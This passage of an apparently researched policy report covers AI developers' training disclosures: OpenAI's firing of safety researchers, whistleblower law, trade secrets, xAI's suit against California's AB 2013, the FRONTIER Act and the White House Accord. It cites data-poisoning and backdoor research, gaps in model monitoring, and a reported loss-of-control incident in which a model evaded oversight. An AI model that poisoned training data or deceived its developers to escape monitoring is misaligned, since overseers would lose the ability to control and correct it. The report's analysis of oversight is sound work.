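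By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. According to The Indian Express (2026), Korbak says he was told, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year before, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

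Their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, dated 8 October, asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter also says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the letter's warning that abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

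OpenAI answered the next day. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, it told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that this was not the only reason, and that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. OpenAI also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

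Neither side has published evidence that would decide the matter. OpenAI hasn't said which policy each person broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. It may have good legal reasons for this, and explaining the leak could confirm the secret information. The researchers say they never got a written explanation, and they infer from the timing that OpenAI punished them for their views. Korbak calls the disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and he is probably right, but they also erased the record most likely to show whether he broke policy.

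OpenAI's history makes many outsiders doubt its account. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, relays Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that he received an official warning for sending the board a memo on weak security, some time before the company dismissed him. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the new firings as a reason to distrust self-policing, though he helps AI whistleblowers and so has a side in the dispute. A pattern of vague explanations justifies suspicion, but it can't show what these three people did. How OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned might be better evidence. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it fired these three.

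### Does the law protect a conversation with METR?

SB 53 lists who may receive a protected report: the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. METR's staff do not manage OpenAI's researchers and are not OpenAI employees, so a report to METR falls outside the list even when OpenAI has invited METR to investigate. Section 1102.5 has a similar list that also leaves out outside evaluators such as METR.

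Korbak and Balesni might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside the company. If they were covered employees and reasonably believed that less readable models posed a specific and substantial danger on the scale SB 53 requires, then telling a manager was protected. If they showed that doing so contributed to their dismissals, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which would then have to produce evidence it has so far kept private.

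The federal bill also seems not to protect reports to outside evaluators. LegisTrack's summary lists the recipients of protected reports as regulators, law enforcement, Congress and internal supervisors. Evaluators might be covered if the final text borrowed a phrase from Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects reports to a "person working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. That could describe someone OpenAI has asked to investigate an incident. But METR insists on its independence from the companies it studies, and would be unlikely to want to argue in court that it was working for one.

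The evaluators may lack protection too. The bill covers independent contractors, but the text from the U.S. Congress describes an employer as someone who pays the covered individual for work. METR takes no money from developers, which helps keep its researchers independent. If a developer threw a METR researcher out for warning a regulator, she might have no claim against it under the bill because it never paid her.

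British law already contains a partial answer. Under the Employment Rights Act, if a worker follows a procedure that her employer has authorised and makes a protected disclosure to someone outside, the law treats it as a disclosure to the employer. The EU directive also lets a company appoint an outsider to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could give METR that role in Europe tomorrow. An American clause built on the British one might read:

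> A developer may not dismiss, discipline or sue a worker for giving information to an outside evaluator with which the developer has a written agreement. This protection applies if the worker reasonably believes that the information concerns a danger from the developer's models or the truth of its safety claims, and uses a channel named in the agreement. If the agreement names no channel, the worker may use any channel that keeps a record. No contract may waive this protection.

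The words "truth of its safety claims" would cover an engineer who finds a grading error, without requiring her to predict 50 deaths. The named channel would protect the company, which could require staff to use Slack and keep the messages. This clause would have protected Korbak's Slack messages to METR if they concerned such a danger. Protection for his use of Signal would have depended on whether anyone had written the rules down.

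The clause is hardest to draft where it deals with secrets about model architecture. Anthropic tells its staff not to share them with METR, and OpenAI guards them just as closely. But the three researchers were worried about a danger in the architecture, so a clause that excluded architecture entirely would not have covered their main concern. The clause would need to let workers take excluded subjects to a government body that can keep secrets, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

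### What insiders know, and what they don't

Employees help auditors most by telling them where to look. Suppose a training run has 200 groups of tasks, one of them is faulty, and the auditor has time to examine ten. Choosing at random gives a 5% chance of finding the faulty group. If an employee names a group and has a 50% chance of being right, examining that group and nine others at random raises the chance to about 52%. Even an unreliable tip can be useful, because the auditor checks it against the records.

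Corporate fraud offers some evidence of how often employees expose wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where a whistleblower can collect part of what the government recovers, the employees' share was 41%. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. These figures may overstate what employees would find in AI training. Fraud usually involves someone who knows they are doing wrong, but both known cases of graders reading chains of thought were accidents, and employees can't report a fault that no one has noticed.

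A whistleblower also sees only part of the company. An engineer who has seen a log entry containing the model's reasoning can refute the claim that "automated graders did not see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning" once someone has verified the entry, but she can't confirm the claim because nobody sees every task in a large run. She may also misunderstand another team's fix for the problem. As with exit interviews, an auditor can test a tip from someone with a grudge but may struggle to hide who gave it.

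Companies have a reasonable case for controlling these conversations. A design secret can be worth billions of dollars, and it can't be taken back once shared in a chat on a personal phone. The same evaluators deal with several rival developers, so one developer's secrets could reach another through a careless remark. Greenblatt, whom OpenAI suspected, has since joined METR. Some lawmakers also want tighter controls. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that would make large AI suppliers report to the Pentagon on how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, and recertify the information at least every 90 days.

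The rules should still be clear. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines are now". thezvi calls the answer an early test of OpenAI's sincerity, since the company would have endorsed open dialogue whether or not it meant it. The lists of approved staff in November's embedded assessments meet part of the request, but do little for an unlisted engineer who has noticed something odd. Clear rules would also help the company show exactly which rule an employee had broken.

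From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly, anonymised information about the reports covered employees make. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, since it could mean that little is wrong or that employees are afraid to report. Audits could provide better evidence if evaluators recorded how they found each fault. In a random half of audits, any employee could speak to the evaluator confidentially through a logged channel, and in the other half only approved staff could. If the open audits found many more confirmed faults for the same hours of work, legislators would have good reason to protect those conversations by law. If they found about the same number and more confidential information leaked, developers could keep their lists of approved staff and say that the public had lost little.

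## Trade secrets and security as reasons for withholding

Some people argue that developers should decide who sees their training details, because the details are valuable to rivals and useful to attackers. Supporters of mandatory publication suspect that companies also withhold facts just to avoid lawsuits or criticism. Which side is right depends on the particular fact being withheld.

### What a rival, an attacker or a critic could use

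Elon Musk's company xAI has argued in the most detail that disclosure would help rivals. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its lawsuit challenging California's training-data law AB 2013, the company says that its data sources, the amounts of data and its cleaning methods are all trade secrets. For legal text, it says, many developers use court websites, but fewer may think of Justia, a free legal site, or the Government Publishing Office. A rival that learned of such a source could immediately collect the same text.

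A published list of crawled domains could also help an attacker. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, studied image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the pictures. For about $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, and that this number barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made the model write gibberish, and nobody has shown that the result holds for frontier models. Still, a developer has a security reason not to publish every domain it crawls. Publication helps defenders too, since Carlini and colleagues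 found the expired domains because the lists were public.

Disclosing other facts would mainly bring lawsuits or criticism. A rival learns nothing useful from the fact that Anthropic's graders read 8% of some models' chains of thought. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, so disclosing a list of training books can cost a developer a lot of money even if no competitor wants the list. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a hearing in another copyright case, in which Meta had named only nine magazine issues, over a 17-year period, as training material. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me".

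The table sorts ten facts by who could use them. Bold type marks those in two classes.

| Fact about training | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| **Data sources** | A little-known legal archive | Rival and attacker |
| **Cleaning methods** | The filter that decides which web pages stay in | Rival and attacker |
| **Architecture** | The technique that reportedly makes Astra's thinking less visible | Rival and embarrassment |
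| Amount of reinforcement learning | The number of attempts in a run | Rival |
| Scoring rules | What earns points in a programming task | Rival |
| Storage of checkpoints | Which servers hold them and who can log in | Attacker |
| **Gaps in monitoring** | A kind of agent session that no monitor covers | Attacker and embarrassment |
| Grading errors | Graders that read the chain of thought | Embarrassment |
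| Ignored warnings | A run that continued after an alarm | Embarrassment |
| Unlicensed material | Pirated books | Embarrassment |

Developers have the weakest case for withholding information about grading errors and ignored warnings, which is also some of the best evidence of how carefully a company trains its models.

### When the secret is the evidence

A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

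The error in GPT-5.4 Thinking shows how answering a safety question can reveal a commercial secret, in this case the size of a training run. OpenAI disclosed only that the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood Research also wanted the number of attempts it had scored, which would settle the safety question. But if OpenAI had said 3 million, anyone could have divided by 1.5% and learned that the run had 200 million attempts. An auditor who had seen the records could instead state that the grader scored fewer than 10 million attempts. Redwood could then rule out the worst cases, while rivals would learn only that the run had fewer than about 670 million attempts.

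A developer can safely publish whether graders saw the chain of thought, but the proof that they did not is in logs full of tasks and scoring rules that would be useful to competitors. Architecture is harder to disclose safely, because a description of how a model reasons without writing down its steps would help competitors build a similar model as well as help safety researchers identify risks.

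### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

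Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it had told familiar evaluators that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

A contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry. Their effect depends on who defines "confidential". If the word covers everything an evaluator learns at the company, the company can block almost any finding and still truthfully say that it does not edit conclusions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting out evaluators' minimum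 conditions, which include independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic later gave METR fairly generous terms on redaction. But an evaluator can soften a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood Research told readers that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had shaped some of their decisions. They stood by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing these influences, because a reader could not have detected them from the text.

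### Sharing without publishing

Courts already use secure rooms for inspecting confidential material. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, the plaintiffs' lawyers could inspect training data at OpenAI's office on a computer without an internet connection. xAI cites the court's order as proof that such data is a trade secret, but the order also shows that an opponent can examine a secret without making it public. The public receives only the inspectors' conclusions and cannot check them. The inspectors depend on what the company gives them. METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps. In 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* said that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their search results from a machine set up for this kind of inspection. The lawyers did not think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI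 disputed their account.

When a report marks its redactions, readers can check the reasoning in the remaining text, see roughly how much is missing and ask about it. They can't tell whether a redaction hides a product secret or a damning number unless the evaluator is free to describe what is missing. Under California's SB 53, developers that redact the safety documents they are required to publish must similarly describe the type of information removed and the reason, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

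Delayed publication eventually lets readers check everything. It suits security flaws particularly well. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it, and auditors could treat a gap in monitoring the same way. Commercial secrets may need a year or more. At the current pace, about three newer models would come out during a one-year delay, and some might have been trained on output from the original, faulty model. The developer could also be tempted to clean up the document during the delay. Publishing a hash of the full text on the first day would let readers detect any later change.

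Publishing a summary and giving the full version to a regulator protects secrets well, provided the regulator can keep them. Readers of the summary can verify very little, and have to trust that officials read and understood the full version. This works better if the regulator must publicly state whether the summary is fair and can punish the company when it is not.

For most facts about training, the best arrangement is probably a redacted public report, plus a reader outside the company who sees the full text and says whether the redactions change the conclusions. Disclosure can then be delayed only for gaps that attackers could exploit.

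### Auditors as a route for theft

Reuters reports that the companies fear embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Sharing a secret with evaluators only slightly increases the number of people who know it. If 1,000 employees can see it and six evaluators are given access, each as likely to leak it as an employee, the expected number of leaks rises by 0.6%. Each evaluator may be a greater risk than an employee, because a spy who broke into the evaluators' laptops could collect the secrets of every developer their organisation visits. But employees also leave, usually for a direct competitor. xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets in August 2025. It also sued OpenAI in a case involving former employees,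 which a judge dismissed in early 2026 with permission to refile, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The proposed precautions have drawbacks. An engineer will be less frank about a mistake if a colleague from security is sitting beside the evaluator. Banning evaluators from working at two developers at once is more reasonable, but it would worsen the shortage of auditors. Keeping the evaluators' notes on the developer's machines and logging what the evaluators open would protect secrets with less effect on what people say.

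### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 requires a public summary, so a developer can't protect its trade secrets by limiting disclosure to secure rooms or trusted readers. xAI sued over the law in December 2025 and published a brief summary a day later. It says the summary reveals no trade secrets, but it fears that California will demand more.

xAI's first argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. A trade secret is valuable only while its owner can exclude others from it, so xAI argues that forced publication destroys the property entirely. It also says that it began investing in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and that the law gives it no way to mark anything as confidential.

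xAI relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property. But in the same case the Court found no taking where Monsanto had submitted data on its pesticides knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose it. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 after California had enacted AB 2013, so it had notice of the law for those models. It could reply that a company needs the government's permission to sell a pesticide but not to offer a chatbot.

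xAI's second argument is that the First Amendment protects a company from being forced to disclose facts it would rather keep private. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. It says that the summaries would not help consumers, who care about how a model performs, and that reports from developers or "outside certifiers" would be more useful. Supporters of mandatory audit could cite the point about outside certifiers. xAI's third argument is that the law is too vague, because it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages.

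In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it informs people who are choosing a product, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The vagueness claim also failed for now, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

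The judge said that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case on 18 November, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found no decision as of 28 November.

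Of xAI's arguments, the one based on free speech matters most for other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a firmer basis to sue and delay a law. California wants the courts to apply the most lenient test, rational basis, which would leave legislators much freer to require disclosure.

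Transformer notes that a victory for xAI on its property claim would probably do less damage to other disclosure laws. SB 53, for example, already lets developers redact trade secrets. California could add the same right to AB 2013, though a developer might then redact most of its summary.

Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the same appeals court has temporarily blocked California's disclosure rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, but that the state may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. If courts treat AI similarly, a state may find it easier to require companies to disclose a plain fact, such as the share of attempts in which graders read the reasoning, than an estimate of catastrophic risk.

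### Has disclosure harmed anyone?

The best-known case of a rival profiting from disclosure began in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI then built GPT on it. But Google's researchers published a complete technical description, which is far more than any audit or disclosure law would make public.

Meta's experience shows the legal risk of disclosing training data. In its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source. Authors sued that July and cited the paper. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta won the main copyright claim in 2025, but other developers have probably noticed that its candour led to a lawsuit. The risk of such lawsuits is a poor argument for secrecy,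 since the authors could hardly have defended their rights without the information.

Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their training data outright and have continued to release new models. They are mostly non-profits or public projects with no market lead to lose, so a frontier developer can fairly say that their experience does not apply to it. Publishing a dataset also carries the risk that someone will find something terrible in it. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) cites the child sexual abuse images that researchers found in a dataset used to train an early image generator. Rashkovich works for a group that supports California in the xAI case, but the example is a good one. The discovery hurt the reputation of LAION, which had compiled the dataset, but it benefited almost everyone else, and LAION withdrew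 the dataset and later released a cleaned version.

LawAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their AB 2013 summaries. This weakens xAI's prediction that disclosure would be disastrous, but the summaries are too vague to show how much harm detailed ones would do. Training methods may not stay secret for long anyway. OpenAI did not reveal how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, hiding the method was not enough to keep a competitor from catching up.

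These few cases are weak evidence because they involve different kinds of disclosure, and none shows specifically what a rival gained from the kind of document that auditors or legislators want. xAI had good reason to give the court a concrete example and did not. It may have feared revealing the secret, but it could have asked to file the details under seal.

An experiment could measure how much disclosure would help competitors and attackers. A developer would prepare the disclosures that a proposed law requires for a finished training run. Several independent teams of engineers would get the same amount of computing power and try to reach a set score with a small model, half of them with the documents and half without. Other teams would try to poison a copy of the data pipeline or evade its monitors, again with and without the documents. If the documents let the engineers reach the score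 with much less computation, or made attacks much easier, developers would have good grounds to restrict those details to auditors. If the documents made little difference, legislators could require publication and be skeptical of further appeals to secrecy.

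## What governments require, what companies promise, and what is enforced

Defenders of developer discretion think companies can agree on safety practices faster than legislators can, and will mostly keep to them. Supporters of mandatory publication and mandatory audit reply that a promise without a penalty lasts only while it is easy to keep. Supporters of state control have little faith in the new laws either, since most let a company write the safety rules it must follow. There is now some evidence for judging between these views, because Europe and several American states have laws for frontier developers, six companies have signed an accord with President Trump, and California has taken OpenAI to court.

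### The main laws and the federal bill

European law imposes its strictest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the American laws start at 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, falls between the two thresholds. The last row of the table describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What the developer must publish | Outside audit | Start | Largest penalty |
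|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the European market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | A summary of training data | None, but the European Commission can send its own experts | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | August 2025 | None of its own; signing helps a company show that it obeys the Act |
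| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework; a report with each new model | None | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Much the same documents as SB 53 | None | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with audits only for those that pass tests of revenue and spending | A safety framework; a report with each new model; a redacted audit report | Yearly, plus assessments at least every six months for the largest developers | Most duties a year after passage | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

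Illinois has gone further than California and New York. Its SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue, in California. Under the FRONTIER Act, a year-long violation could cost $365 million. A small fine may still deter a company that is about to go public, since investors would want to know why a state had penalised it for misleading people about safety.

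California and New York require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but leave most of the content to the company. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Dean Ball considers this a possible strength of California's SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher, whose group, the Midas Project, tracks companies' safety policies, agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules. She compares the problem with accounting, where nobody would let a listed company write its own audit rules, and an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator.

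### Training runs and unreleased models

The EU AI Act applies to models that a developer places on the European market, and mostly does not cover models that a company uses only for its own internal work. For models on the market, the developer must keep technical documents on the training process, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The last item is the closest any of these laws comes to covering the scoring rules used in reinforcement learning. The European AI Office can request the documents, but the public cannot.

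The Code of Practice adds some checks before release. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set points in development, for example when training reaches a given amount of computation. They also describe their training methods in a report to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, and every three months the company must send California's emergency services office a summary of such risks. New York's law follows California's closely on this. Neither state requires a company to disclose how it trained a model, and both require the public report when a company releases a model.

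SB 53's incident rules also have a gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report under that provision. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no such condition for loss of control and would give developers 72 hours to report it.

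None of these laws would clearly require a company to tell the public that its graders had read the chain of thought. Even the FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly false statements only in the report that accompanies a model, and only on subjects the report must cover, such as the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The Act would therefore probably cover a false claim about graders if the company used it in that report to argue that the model was safe, as OpenAI might, but not if the claim appeared only in a blog post.

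### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The bill would require a yearly compliance audit for any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, and would have a right of access to the necessary records, systems and staff. The company could forbid copying or note-taking and make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises. The company would choose and pay the auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the result.

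A compliance audit achieves little if the framework is weak. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53, and Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find the company had followed it, because it is easy to follow. The federal bill partly answers this objection. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The IVO would examine internal use as well as released models, and would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, which leaves the company less room to bargain over the wording.

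The standard for "good enough" is surprisingly permissive. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If *B* is the benefit, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do, a simple reading is

*B* > *p* × *H*

A 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion has an expected cost of $100 billion, so an IVO that valued a model's benefits at $200 billion could approve the model. With a 5% chance, the expected cost would be $500 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently estimate such chances precisely enough to tell 1% from 5%, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite verdicts.

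An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified later fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems, but it may also tempt it to recommend every correction it can think of, so that it can later say it warned the developer.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Supporters of state control want the government to have this power, but the bill would limit it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the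 order, and the secretary would have to justify it.

The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Even if a licence were ready on the day the rules were due, these developers might not need an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### The bill's chances

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

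The sponsors are still changing how the bill would treat state laws. The July version would bar states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a different approach that would keep state laws stronger than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full new text was not yet public. The new approach would protect Illinois' audits if they counted as stronger, but someone would have to decide which law protects people more.

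The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast about adoption, and is little help in judging what audits would cost.

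The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump opposes federal legislation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them. The bill has Republican sponsors, so this is possible, but it would be difficult.

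The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. Several states have passed new AI laws since the order.

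### California's rules for auditors

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and Mondaq explains how the two laws work.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit when a financial or personal interest could be expected to affect their judgement. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations.

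The definition of a covered audit includes only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator's check of a developer's claim that graders never saw the chain of thought might fall outside it, because no California law requires developers to keep the chain of thought from graders.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers have one legal incentive to hire them, because if someone later sues over harm from a model, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A court might treat the audit as evidence that the developer took care. But if the audit found a serious fault and the developer ignored it, the audit could presumably help the plaintiff, so a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to commission one.

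Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of their deadlines forward. Officials must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and open the registry the same year. He also used the order to ask for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers, have them verify safety frameworks, require a "kill switch" that the government could check, and extend incident reports to loss of control. The last proposal would close the gap in SB 53. Any of these proposals could turn a system for licensing auditors into a requirement that developers admit them, but California has not yet imposed that requirement.

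### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems
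2. give an internal team the power to check these controls
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports

The first commitment explicitly covers training, which most of the state laws do not. But the auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four points requires publishing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore claim to have complied whether its auditor read the training logs or only a description of how the company keeps them.

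There is also no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump explained that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can do a good deal if a company lets them in. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, and according to its text, it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

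The companies met administration officials again on 3 December and set dates. According to CNA (2026), each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They must also announce by then how they will put the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

Dates make the promises much easier to check. By the new year, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. But a company meets the December deadline by signing a contract, however little it lets the auditor see, and few qualified auditors are available at four weeks' notice. OpenAI can name the four organisations it signed up in November, and Anthropic can name METR.

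### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord has a precedent in the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023, on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined how well 16 companies had kept them by the end of 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff access model weights, and gave a point for each yes supported by the company's own published documents.

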